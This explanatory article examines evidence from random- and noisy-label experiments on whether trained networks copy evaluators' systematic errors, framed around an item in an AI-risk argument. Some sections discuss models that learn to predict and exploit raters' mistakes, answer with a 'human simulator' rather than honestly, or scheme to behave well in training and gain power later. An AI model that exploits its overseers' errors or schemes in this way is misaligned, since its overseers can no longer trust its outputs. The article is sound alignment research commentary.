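# What neural networks that fit random and wrong labels show about training on evaluators' mistakes

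## The claim that training reproduces evaluators' mistakes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. To train one, engineers collect examples, pair each with a label, which is the recorded answer for that example, and run a procedure that changes the weights until the network's outputs come close to the labels. Labels come from an evaluator, which can be a person, a program or another model, and evaluators make mistakes. A wrong label is one that differs from what the designers intended.

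Wrong labels are a long-standing problem in machine learning, and they are now part of an argument about AI risk. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If training reproduces the raters' mistakes along with their good judgment, a more capable model may just be better at producing answers that people wrongly approve of. Some writers expect this, while others point to networks that learned the right answers even though many of their training labels were wrong.

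### How a network learns from labels

A network that sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes outputs ten probabilities for each image, which add up to one. Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far these outputs are from the recorded labels. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded label. The loss on an image is about 0.11 if the network gave the recorded label 90%, and about 2.30 if it gave it 10%.

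Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The computer works out which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss on a batch of examples, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, then goes on to the next batch. One pass over the whole training set is an epoch. Image classifiers often train for dozens of epochs or more, so a network can be trained on the same wrong label many times.

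Training error is the share of training examples on which the network's top answer differs from the recorded label. Test error is the same share on examples that the engineers held back from training. A network with low training error and high test error has fitted its training examples without learning much that carries over to new ones.

Test error can be misleading here because people label the test set too. If the same people labeled the training and test sets and made the same kind of mistake in both, a network that copies the mistake gets a better test score than one that avoids it. In *All that Glitters*, Michael Hardy (2025) found a version of this problem in expert ratings of classroom teaching, where standard metrics computed on poor labels could mask the quality of both the labels and the models.

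### Yudkowsky's item 20

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known statement of this worry in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. In item 20 he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a model that faithfully learns from their feedback learns a distorted description of what people prefer. He argues that "the best predictive explanation for human answers is one that predicts the systematic errors", including the higher scores that people will give in the cases that fool them. He concludes that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized what human operators reward would kill those operators.

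It is not very controversial that people err in predictable ways. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell made this point in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) and added that some ways of asking a question yield better answers than others because they interact differently with human biases. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, responded to Yudkowsky's list. One mostly agreed with item 20 but found it misleading, because a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model cannot easily exploit the remaining systematic errors. Another accepted the literal statement but was unsure whether people could build enough self-correction into the feedback that matters most. The team acknowledged that its ratings mixed agreement with a statement and agreement about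 how dangerous it is, so they are weak evidence of agreement about the danger.

The word "systematic" matters in item 20. An evaluator's error is random if, given the right answer, it does not depend on the particular input or response, as when a rater's finger slips on one image in fifty. A systematic error depends on features of the input or response, so someone who knew those features could predict it. For example, a rater might approve long answers because they look thorough. Human mistakes in image labeling can be systematic too. Lim, Larson and Leach, in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, examined CIFAR-10N, a collection of small photographs labeled by human annotators, and found that the wrong labels that challenge networks can fall on tight clusters of similar images.

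### What the best possible predictor outputs

A short calculation gives item 20 its force. Fix an input x, and let P(y | x) be the probability that the evaluators record label y for an input like x. If the network outputs probabilities q(y), its expected cross-entropy on x is

−Σ P(y | x) log q(y) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ q),

where the sum runs over the classes. H(P), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the recorded label is, and nothing in the network can change it. KL(P ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true frequencies of the recorded labels. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals P. So the model that minimizes expected cross-entropy outputs P(recorded label | input). The right answer appears nowhere in the formula except through its influence on what the evaluators write down.

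Suppose someone takes a ten-class dataset with correct labels and replaces 30% of the labels with ones drawn at random from all ten classes. About a tenth of the replacements will happen to be correct, so each input has a 73% chance of having the right label and a 3% chance of having each wrong one. The ideal predictor outputs exactly these probabilities, so its top answer is right on every input even though 27% of the labels are wrong. The wrong labels do lower its confidence in that answer. A model that gave 99% to the right class and split the rest evenly among the others would have a higher expected loss, about 1.84 compared with 1.18 for the ideal predictor.

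Suppose instead that the raters are nearly perfect except on one recognizable kind of input, which makes up 5% of the data and to which they give the same wrong label 95% of the time. Fewer than 5% of all labels are wrong. But the ideal predictor assigns that wrong label a 95% probability on every input of this kind, so its top answer is wrong on the full 5% of the data. This makes it slightly less accurate than the raters, who labeled a few of these inputs correctly.

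The share of wrong labels is thus a poor guide to the damage, which depends on whether some wrong label outnumbers the right one on a group of inputs that the network can tell apart from the rest. Random errors are usually spread across many wrong labels, so none of them outnumbers the right one. But random errors can also favor one label. If annotators wrote "1" for 60% of all sevens, whatever the image looked like, the ideal predictor would call every seven a one. Spreading also helps less when there are fewer options, and when a rater can only approve or disapprove, every error for a given input is the same wrong answer.

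The effect of the mistakes also depends on how people use the output. In the 73% example, the system would still be right if it always gave its most probable answer. If it instead picked answers at random according to their probabilities, as language models often do when they write text, it would be wrong 27% of the time.

The same arithmetic explains a good part of an exchange in Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024). The pessimist, Doomimir, holds that raters' mistakes push training towards a model of the process that gives approval. The optimist, Simplicia, finds this plausible "as philosophy" but cannot reconcile it with networks that learned handwritten digits from twenty noisy labels for every correct one. If the twenty noisy labels are spread evenly over ten digits, the right digit gets three labels out of 21 and every other digit gets two, so an ideal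 predictor would still choose the right one. Learning from so faint a signal is impressive, but the errors in these labels are random, and a commenter on the dialogue answered with item 20.

The formula describes the minimum of the loss, and a real training run may end up somewhere else. Literal loss optimization is the hypothesis that training arrives at whatever scores best on the recorded signal, including where the record is wrong. The formula shows what would follow if this hypothesis were true, but it isn't evidence for the hypothesis, since real networks train on limited data, start from particular weights and stop at some point. Yudkowsky's sentence in item 20 about perfect learning and perfect maximizing is a conditional, and quoting that item alone makes his position look simpler than it is. In item 16 of the same list, he argues that training hard on an exact loss does not create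 a system that goes on pursuing that loss in new environments, much as humans do not explicitly pursue genetic fitness.

### Memorized labels and learned patterns

The calculation used expected loss, which is an average over all the inputs the network might receive. Training lowers the average over a finite list of examples, and that average has a different minimum. If every image appears in the list once, a network reaches the lowest possible training loss by assigning 100% probability to each recorded label, including those entered by mistake. A network can therefore learn a wrong label in two ways.

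One is memorization, which means fitting an example's label only because that example was in the training set. Suppose an annotator accidentally labels a clear picture of a frog as a truck. A network can memorize this label and will then call that picture a truck. The mistake mostly won't affect how the network labels other frogs, since nothing about frogs in general predicts it, but a network that has memorized thousands of such mistakes may also do worse on similar pictures.

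The other way a network can reproduce mistakes is to learn a pattern of errors as a rule. If annotators label nearly all frogs photographed on asphalt as trucks, the network can learn that pattern like any other regularity in the data. It doesn't need to memorize individual images, and it will apply the rule to frogs that weren't in the training data. Adding more data with the same pattern of errors only makes the rule easier to learn.

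Testing a network on new inputs with trustworthy labels distinguishes memorized mistakes from learned patterns of error, because a memorized mistake mostly stays with its own example while a learned pattern shows up again. The finding that networks can fit labels assigned entirely at random bears directly only on memorization, since random labels contain no rule connecting inputs to errors that a network could learn. The finding is therefore not evidence that training will pick up raters' biases, and a network's tolerance of random errors doesn't show that it will avoid learning them.

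### Predicting the rater or judging as the rater would

A network may reproduce a pattern of errors for different reasons, and the reasons matter once inputs become unusual. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), drew this distinction in a 2015 post, "Two Kinds of Generalization", which Davis recounts in the comments under his dialogue. A system for labeling videos might predict what label a human would assign, or it might connect videos with descriptions directly, in roughly the way a human brain does.

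On ordinary videos the two systems' outputs agree. But suppose a video shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who classifies it as an apple. A good predictor of human labelers may well output "apple", because some labelers would take the money. A system that judges the video directly, the way a labeler would, finds text but no fruit. Christiano thought that which system a search finds depends on the kind of model it favors. A search for simple Turing machines, meaning short programs however long they run, would tend to find the predictor of humans. A search for small circuits, where every step of computation adds to the size, would tend to find the direct judge.

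He returned to the problem in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), this time considering a model that answers questions about the world and is trained only on questions people can answer reliably. The hope is that it learns to answer honestly, even on questions no human could have answered, but it may instead learn to give whatever answer scores well. Christiano gives two reasons training might favor this. First, if the training data contain predictable errors, a model that anticipates them gets a lower loss than an honest one. Second, a model that already has to predict people for its main task can reuse that machinery, whereas honest answers may require new machinery to put its knowledge into words.

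The 5% example shows how large the first of these pressures might be. On the mislabeled kind, a model that predicts the raters' labels has an average loss of about 0.20, while a model equally confident in the right answer has a loss of 2.85. Averaged over the whole dataset, the difference is about 0.13. Gradient descent can act on a difference of that size, but the difference shrinks in proportion to the mislabeled kind's share of the data.

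A commenter on Christiano's post noticed that open-ended answers create some pressure even without errors, because many wordings are correct and a model needs information about the person to predict which one they would write. Christiano replied that one could train instead on judgments that one answer is unambiguously worse than another, though he thought this still had many problems. He had proposed a fuller remedy in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* (2021), which tries to remove the learning process's bias towards predicting human answers, but he soon wrote that he did not think he had succeeded.

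ARC later gave the distinction clearer names, "human simulator" and "direct translator". ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) concerns models that have information about events their evaluators cannot see, such as tampering with a camera. In the example from ARC's *ELK prize results*, a camera watches a diamond on a pedestal. The diamond stays in place in one possible future and is gone in another, but the footage is identical. A human simulator reports that the diamond is there in both cases, as a person watching the footage would, while a direct translator reports that it is gone in the second.

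A network can go wrong on the mislabeled 5% without modeling the rater. It only has to learn the rule "this kind gets that label", and a system that judges as people do would also share their honest misjudgments. A predictor of raters would, in addition, make mistakes on new inputs that resemble no mistake in the training data, such as the bribe. Yudkowsky's item 20 is about this stronger case, since he describes what the model learns as a psychological concept. An experiment could therefore find that networks copy a pattern of errors and still leave his larger claim open. Davis regards the likelihood that training produces a predictor of raters as a complicated empirical question, which reasoning about perfect learners in the limit cannot settle.

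### What each kind of evidence could show

Training networks on purely random labels can show how much they can memorize. Datasets that mix wrong labels with right ones can show more, because they test the formula's prediction that the top answer should stay right until some wrong label becomes as common as the right one. If accuracy falls earlier, limited data or the training process must be responsible. Measuring the order in which a network learns can establish whether it picks up the common pattern before it memorizes the exceptions. If it does, stopping training early would keep the network from learning many single wrong labels, but it would keep the network from learning a pattern of errors only if that pattern were harder to learn than the truth.

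Theorems can establish what minimizes a given loss under an assumed kind of error, but they apply to real training only as far as that assumption holds. Studies of real annotators can test the assumption by measuring how much of human error is systematic. Researchers who look inside a network that outputs a wrong label may find that it still represents the right one, which would mean that training changed the network's output without removing its knowledge of the right label.

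Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels comes closer to item 20. The weaker model makes systematic errors, and experimenters who have the correct answers can measure how often the student repeats those errors on new inputs and whether more capable students repeat them more or less. Unlike experiments with a fixed list of labels, those with faulty rewards or with chatbots trained on human ratings can test what happens when the model's own responses determine which mistakes the evaluator can make.

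## Experiments that replace every label with a random one

The best-known evidence that networks can fit wrong labels comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on real datasets and then on copies where they had replaced every label with a random class. Statisticians use similar randomization tests to see whether a method finds patterns in data that has none. If networks could learn only real regularities, they would have made no progress on the copies.

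### The 2016 experiments

Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The team trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns. It also trained two multilayer perceptrons, simpler networks with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors. The random labels stayed fixed throughout training, so a frog labeled "truck" on the first pass kept that label on every later pass. The team switched off the regularizers, which are techniques meant to discourage overfitting, and kept the other training settings.

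| Network | Weights | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75–89.31% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07–81.22% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39–53.35% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39–50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

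The ranges for true labels come from turning the regularizers on and off. The networks trained on random labels got 10% on the test set, the same as guessing.

The networks went through the training set several times before they began to fit the random labels, and after that they converged quickly. According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), a retrospective on the experiment, random labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long to fit as true ones.

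Zhang and colleagues then altered the images instead of the labels. They shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, then shuffled each image differently, and finally replaced the images with random noise. The networks still fitted the training set. Inception began to converge sooner on noise than on photographs with random labels. They guessed that two noise images differ more from each other than two photographs of the same kind of object do, which makes it easier to give them different labels.

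ImageNet was a harder test, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network matched 95.20% of the random labels, although nobody had tuned its settings for the task. It still matched 91.18% with two regularizers on: dropout, which randomly blanks out part of a layer's output during training, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. With weight decay alone, it matched 87.81%.

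With weight decay on, AlexNet failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels, while Inception and the three-layer perceptron still fitted 100% of them. Inception also fitted more than 99% of the random labels when the team altered the images slightly on every pass, though this took more epochs and a changed setting. So ordinary regularizers can sometimes prevent memorization, but in these experiments they usually didn't.

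### Why a large enough network can fit any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a small network can in principle fit any labels. For any n different inputs, each made of d numbers, and any outputs chosen for them, there is a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights that produces those outputs.

The construction first turns each input into a single number x, by multiplying its d entries by d weights and adding up the results. Almost any choice of weights gives the n inputs n different values, which can be sorted so that x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. The network has n hidden units, and each has a threshold bⱼ that lies just below xⱼ and above the value before it. Its output is

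f(x) = Σ wⱼ max(x − bⱼ, 0),

so a unit contributes nothing to inputs below its threshold. Only the first unit responds to x₁, and w₁ can be chosen to make the output there correct. The first two units respond to x₂. Since w₁ is already settled, w₂ can make up whatever difference remains, and so on up to xₙ. The d weights of the first step, the n thresholds and the n output weights make 2n + d.

Suppose the values are 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the desired outputs are 1, 0 and 1. The output weights then have to be 2, −6 and 10. The network gives the desired output at all three points, but at x = 4 it outputs 7, a number that appears nowhere in the data. The theorem doesn't constrain the network's outputs between or beyond the training points.

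For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colors, the formula gives 102,352 weights. The smallest network in the experiments had more than ten times as many. Deeper networks need even fewer weights, and *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) uses a construction in which the number grows roughly as d + √n. But the precision of each weight may then have to grow to about √n bits, so together the weights can still hold on the order of n bits. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, while the experiments showed that gradient descent finds weights that fit.

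### What happened to the generalization bounds

The result surprised learning theorists because of how they then explained generalization. A typical bound limits test error, with high probability, to the training error plus a measure of how flexible the whole family of possible networks is, plus a small term that shrinks as the amount of data grows. One such measure is Rademacher complexity. Theorists compute it by assigning each training input +1 or −1 by a coin flip, finding the network in the family that best matches the flips, and averaging the match over many sets of flips. A family that can match every set scores 1, the maximum.

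The random-label experiments come close to measuring this quantity directly, and they suggest it is near 1. At that value, the bound guarantees only that test error is at most about 100%, which is true of any classifier. VC dimension, an older measure of the same kind of flexibility, has the same problem. Another approach, uniform stability, measures how much the trained network can change when one training example is replaced. But it depends on the training algorithm and not on the labels, so it can't explain why the same algorithm generalizes from true labels but not from random ones. The experiments don't rule out bounds that depend on the particular data and the particular network that training found.

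### From what networks can fit to what they tend to learn

It is tempting to conclude that networks will fit evaluators' mistakes because they can fit anything. The experiment itself contains the reason for doubt. The small Inception network that memorized 50,000 random labels got 85.75% of test images right when it trained on true labels with every regularizer off. It could have memorized those labels as well, and a network that had only memorized them would have scored about 10%. (It probably did memorize some of them, since its training accuracy was 100%.)

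Random labels also leave no rule to find, so once a network gives every class a 10% probability, it can lower the training loss further only by learning individual examples. Networks trained with gradient descent did this. The result is limited evidence for literal loss optimization. It shows that training can match the recorded labels almost perfectly on the training examples when memorizing is the only way to do so, but not what training does when a correct rule would also lower the loss.

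Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same random CIFAR-10 labels. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, they grew more confident as training went on but also disagreed more with each other, and their predictions for a given test image were spread evenly over the classes. Memorizing the random labels therefore didn't produce the consistent mistakes on new images that a learned bias would cause.

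A network that memorizes random labels can still learn something about images in general, so memorizing isn't quite the same as filling in a lookup table. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, found that the first layer's weights aligned with the main ways small patches of the images vary. A network first trained on 20,000 randomly labeled images could then learn 25,000 fresh images faster than one starting from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. With other settings it learned them more slowly, and in both cases its final test accuracy on real labels was lower than that of a network trained from scratch.

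Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested more directly whether spare capacity leads to memorization. They trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on half of all possible problems in division modulo a prime number. They also measured how long the same models took to memorize an equal amount of random labels. Some models had ample capacity to memorize every training answer but still solved the unseen problems without delay, because they could learn the rule faster than they could memorize. Larger models memorized faster, and past a certain size they memorized the training answers first and learned the rule later, a sequence known as grokking. The size at which memorizing random labels became faster than learning the rule roughly predicted the size at which grokking began, though the prediction was consistently somewhat off.

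The tendency therefore depends partly on speed, and this result doesn't suggest that larger models are safer. But the task had an exact rule and no wrong labels, so it can't show whether a model would keep using the rule if some of the recorded answers contradicted it.

The difference between what networks can fit and what they tend to learn has also come up in the debate about AI risk. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses a counting argument: many possible goals would lead a model to behave well in training so as to gain power later, while few other goals would earn high reward, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. Far more functions fit the training data and fail elsewhere than fit it and generalize, so by the same logic networks should always overfit, and they don't.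 They don't cite the random-label experiments, but they point to networks that other researchers deliberately trained to fit the training set and fail on new data. This shows that such networks exist and that ordinary training avoids them. Carlsmith replied with an analogy about guessing where Bob had dinner in a city full of Chinese restaurants. If Bob plays golf even though the city is also full of cinemas, that is little evidence about his taste in food. Likewise, the absence of overfitting is little evidence about schemers unless someone shows that the same bias in training works against both. Others, including the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, objected that the parody counts functions when it should count the programs or weight settings that produce them. Simple functions have more of these, so a proper count predicts generalization. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) grants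 such arguments some weight but warns that the answer depends on which space one counts in.

None of this settles whether networks copy evaluators' mistakes. A commenter accepted the essay's core point and added, citing Yudkowsky's item 20, that the simplest generalization may not be the one people want.

### How much a network can store, and where

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much small language models can memorize by training them on sequences of 64 tokens. A token normally stands for a word or part of a word, but here each was drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a model could predict the sequences better than chance only by memorizing them. Each token carried 11 bits of information and each sequence 704. The team calculated how many bits a trained model saved compared with guessing, and increased the amount of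 data until the total stopped rising.

The amount of data memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision went unused. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, since gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data. They also depend on the setup. Song and Ye measured only about 0.785 bits per parameter when their Transformers memorized random labels.

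By this standard, the labels in the original CIFAR-10 experiment needed little of the network's capacity. Fifty thousand random choices among ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit for each weight in the small Inception network. A large language model could store human ratings even more easily. A million random approvals and disapprovals contain a million bits, while a model with 8 billion parameters could hold nearly 29 billion bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. Such a model has plenty of room for every mistake in a typical set of ratings, though far too little to memorize the 15 trillion tokens of text on which developers have trained models of that size.

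When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, models memorized individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity, then began to rely more on general patterns. One explanation they mention is that a full model has to share information between examples. That may be partly right, but a model doesn't have to be full to generalize, since the image classifiers and Song and Ye's smaller Transformers generalized with capacity left over.

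Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked at where in a network memorization becomes possible. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet's true labels and gave every image a second, random label. A small added layer, called a head, was trained to predict the random label from the network's internal activity, without influencing the rest of the network. By the end of training, a head near the output got about 70% of the random labels right. When they put a head after each of the network's 12 blocks, the first head could predict almost none of the random labels, while later heads did well.

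This means that the network's later layers represented individual training images distinctly enough for a simple layer to attach an arbitrary label to each. The network had not stored the random labels, which it never received. Attaching arbitrary labels this way failed with an untrained network, and also with one from the early epochs, even when the team trained a new head on it from scratch. Learning the true classes had therefore made it easier to memorize arbitrary labels.

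### What changes with few passes over the data

No network can beat chance on its first pass through a list of random labels, because nothing it has seen helps predict the next label, so it needs repeated passes to memorize them. Attri and Guth found that the number of passes needed to fit 95% of the training labels followed the formula a + b/n, where n is the number of training images. The value of b was about 75,000 in every condition, while a was about 10 for true labels, 35 for random labels and 29 for random pixels. This comes to roughly 12, 36 and 31 passes on all 50,000 images, and 34, 59 and 53 on a sixteenth of them. Each random label therefore needed fewer repetitions when there were more of them to learn, and Attri and Guth could not explain why.

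Spare capacity also reduces the number of passes a model needs to fit random labels, but only up to a point. In Song and Ye's fitted formula, a model needs about 3,100 passes if the labels would fill half its capacity, 37 if they would fill a tenth, and 15 at the lowest share they tested. Even hundreds of passes can be too few for a very large dataset. Morris and colleagues trained one model on 8 million random sequences for about 250 passes, and it stored only a little over half as much as it did from smaller datasets.

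Developers usually train large language models with only one or a few passes over most of the text, and often over the human ratings too. If the results for small networks hold for these models, most isolated mistakes in such data will have little effect on them. The results may not hold fully, since larger models memorize faster and duplicated examples appear more often in training.

A single pass through the training data offers no such protection against patterns of error. If raters make the same mistake on thousands of inputs, the network is trained on it thousands of times in that one pass.

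## Experiments that mix wrong labels with right ones

Few evaluators label purely at random. When some labels are right, a network can both learn a rule and memorize the exceptions, and the outcome depends a lot on how the experimenters mix right and wrong labels.

### Replacing labels and adding labels

In the same 2016 paper, Zhang and colleagues also replaced increasing shares of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained networks until they fitted the whole training set. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to 90%, the error rate of random guessing. The networks learned the patterns that remained in the data and memorized the random labels.

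Replacing labels adds wrong ones and removes right ones at the same time. With 80% of the labels replaced, only 10,000 of the 50,000 images are sure to keep the right one. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) separated the two effects by keeping all the correctly labeled examples and adding α randomly labeled ones for each.

| Dataset | Network | Random labels per clean one (α) | Share of labels that are right | Share for each wrong class | Test accuracy |
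|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ten handwritten digits) | 4-layer convolutional | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 101-layer residual | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 18-layer residual | 5 | 16.75% | 0.08% | 70% (right class among the top five answers) |

On MNIST, the right digit was only one percentage point more common than each wrong one. A perceptron with no hidden layers reached only 40% accuracy at that noise level, and larger networks generally did better. The accuracies may be slightly inflated, because the team tried four learning rates (step sizes) at each noise level and kept the best result.

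The main experiments reused the clean images to make noisy examples, so one picture of a seven could appear 101 times under conflicting labels. No network can fit all of those labels, but that doesn't seem to be why memorization did so little harm. The results were essentially the same when the team took 2,500 clean MNIST images and put the random labels on other images instead.

### Why the added labels did so little harm

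Rolnick and colleagues trained on batches of 128 examples. With 100 random labels per clean one, a batch contains on average only one or two examples whose labels are sure to be right. But the random labels pull the network's outputs in all directions, so averaging over the batch cancels most of their effect. The remaining effect is to push all the classes towards equal probability, which lowers the network's confidence without favoring any wrong answer. The clean examples, by contrast, all push towards the right answer.

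The team tested this explanation by working out the average exactly. With m classes, and q(k) for the probability that the network gives to class k, the expected loss on an image is

−[1/(1 + α)] log q(right class) − [α/(m(1 + α))] Σ log q(k),

where the sum runs over all the classes. The first term is lowest when the network is certain of the right class, and the second when it gives every class the same probability. Raising α shifts the weight from the first term to the second. The team trained a small convolutional network on this formula, using clean MNIST labels only, and its accuracy did not fall as α rose. With actual random labels accuracy did fall, but less with large batches than with small ones. Lower learning rates also helped, perhaps because smaller steps spread the averaging over more batches.

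Cancellation is never exact with limited data. Suppose a network cannot tell apart a group of images that has 100 clean labels and 10,000 random ones spread over ten classes. The right label should appear about 1,100 times and each wrong one about 1,000 times. The difference between two such counts typically varies by about 45 by chance, so one of the nine wrong labels could still outnumber the right one despite its expected lead of 100. With ten times as much data of both kinds, the expected lead grows to 1,000, while the chance variation grows to only about 140.

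By this reasoning, the number of clean examples a network needs should grow roughly in proportion to α. Rolnick and colleagues found that it grew slightly faster than α over the whole range they tested. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, their network needed about 2,000 clean labels when α was 10 and about 10,000 when α was 50. The total number of labels rose much more steeply, from 22,000 to 510,000. Rolnick and colleagues concluded that losing correct examples does more damage than gaining noisy ones, which helps explain why accuracy fell so much faster in the 2016 design.

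The effect of wrong labels also depends on which inputs get them. When the team added randomly labeled pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only about half as much as when the mislabeled pictures came from CIFAR-10 itself. Adding randomly labeled static did not lower accuracy. Networks can memorize labels for static, as the earlier experiments showed, but this has little effect on how they classify photographs.

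### Errors that favor one wrong label

Real annotators don't spread their mistakes evenly, so Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise that favored particular wrong digits. They fixed α at 20, which makes the right digit 14.3% of the labels, and varied a number δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 0, each wrong digit makes up 9.5% of the labels. At δ = 1, the most common wrong digit is as common as the right one, and the others decrease in even steps. They tested three versions, in which the favored wrong digit was the one networks most often confuse with the right digit, the one they least often confuse with it, or one chosen at random.

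Over nearly the whole range of δ, accuracy in all three versions stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise. Near δ = 1 it dropped sharply, from close to 90% to around 50%, which is about how well a network would do if it had to choose between two equally common labels. Bias towards random digits lowered accuracy slightly more than bias towards easily confused ones.

The paper states two assumptions that limit what its results show. First, a wrong label could depend on the true class but not on the image, which is known as class-conditional noise. Sevens might often be labeled as ones, but a badly written seven was no more likely to be mislabeled than a neat seven. Second, the errors occurred by chance and were not chosen by an adversary to do the most harm. So even the "structured" errors were random in the sense that matters for Yudkowsky's item 20, because nothing in an image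 could help a network predict which sevens had the wrong label.

### A theorem for evenly spread errors

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that evenly spread errors need not do any lasting harm. Suppose there are K classes, and each label is wrong with probability a, in which case it is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 other classes. Let r(k) be the probability that an input truly belongs to class k, and s(k) the probability that its recorded label is k. Then

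s(k) = a/(K − 1) + [1 − aK/(K − 1)] r(k).

The first part is the same for every class. When a is below (K − 1)/K, the bracket is positive, so a class with a higher true probability also has a higher recorded probability. The most probable recorded label is therefore the most probable true class, and finding it doesn't require knowing a. With ten classes and 80% of labels wrong, a picture that is certainly a frog is labeled "frog" 20% of the time and given each other label 8.9% of the time.

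The threshold is 90% wrong labels for ten classes and 50% for two. At the threshold, the labels contain no information about the input. In the hardest MNIST experiment, 89.1% of the labels were wrong, just under the threshold. The threshold also explains why Davis corrected the dialogue, which first had twenty wrong labels for every correct one. If each of the nine wrong digits is rarer than the right one, there must be fewer than nine wrong labels for every correct one. Davis therefore changed "wrong" to "noisy", since some random labels are correct by chance.

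In the other half of the proof, Priebe and colleagues assume that the training method is consistent, meaning that its estimates of the recorded-label probabilities become exact, on average, as the amount of data grows without limit. Earlier theorems had proved that certain networks are consistent, including some with more weights than training examples, provided that the starting weights, step size and number of steps are suitable. A consistent method trained on the noisy labels eventually does as well as the best possible classifier trained on clean ones.

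The consistency requirement limits which methods the theorem covers. AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple rules, meets it if training stops at the right time and the rules are varied enough. Without such a guarantee, even evenly spread errors can badly damage AdaBoost. The theorem also doesn't establish how much data a network needs. In the team's experiments, which did not enforce consistency, convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 lost accuracy very slowly until close to the threshold.

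Training tolerates a smaller share of wrong labels when the errors are uneven. When Priebe and colleagues gave all of a class's mislabeled examples the label of one other class, the threshold fell from 90% to 50%, as if there were only two classes. With two classes, some harm can remain no matter how much data there is if evaluators err more often on one class than the other. A 1992 result, which the theorem extends, shows that if evaluators mislabel 10% of one class and 30% of the other, a consistent method can end up with as much as twice the lowest achievable error. The extra error occurs only on inputs whose true class is uncertain, because on clear-cut inputs the lowest achievable error is zero, and so is twice that amount.

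### The argument over item 20

Commenters on Davis's LessWrong dialogue argued about the MNIST result. One quoted the claim that networks generalize well even when wrong labels lean towards confusing classes, and took it as evidence against item 20. The same comment cited experiments in which strong models learn from weaker ones. The commenter later narrowed their argument, saying that labeling mistakes will make some things go meaningfully wrong but that item 20 is not an obvious reason to expect catastrophe.

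A defender of item 20 replied that the experiment is consistent with it, though not very relevant either way. The right digit was always the most common label or tied for it, and accuracy collapsed at the tie. If a wrong digit had been more common, the network would presumably have learned that one. Item 20 is about cases where raters' most common answer differs from the one they would give if they understood the situation better.

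The critic objected that labeling many but not most of the ones as sevens is also a regular error that can be described briefly. If networks learned such errors, accuracy should have fallen gradually as the errors became more common, but it didn't.

The defender answered that accuracy hides what the network learned, because it counts only the most probable answer. A network that matches the labels by giving "seven" a 20% probability on pictures of ones still answers "one". Accuracy should therefore stay nearly flat until the wrong label is as common as the right one, fall to about 50% at that point, and drop towards zero once the wrong label is more common.

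One commenter replied that accuracy falls sooner than this account predicts. With five random labels per clean one on ImageNet, the right class is still about 200 times as common as any single wrong one. That should leave top-1 accuracy unchanged, and certainly top-5 accuracy, yet accuracy declined as noise increased. The commenter suggested that the network might have too little data to learn to ignore the noise.

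That suggestion is probably right. Rolnick and colleagues kept the number of clean examples fixed, so a loss of clean examples can't explain the decline. The decline disappeared in their MNIST experiment with the exact average, which left no chance variation. The defender's account seems to describe what happens with unlimited averaging, and real training falls short of that. The shortfall makes networks worse than the ideal predictor of recorded labels, but it isn't evidence that they resist the evaluators' errors.

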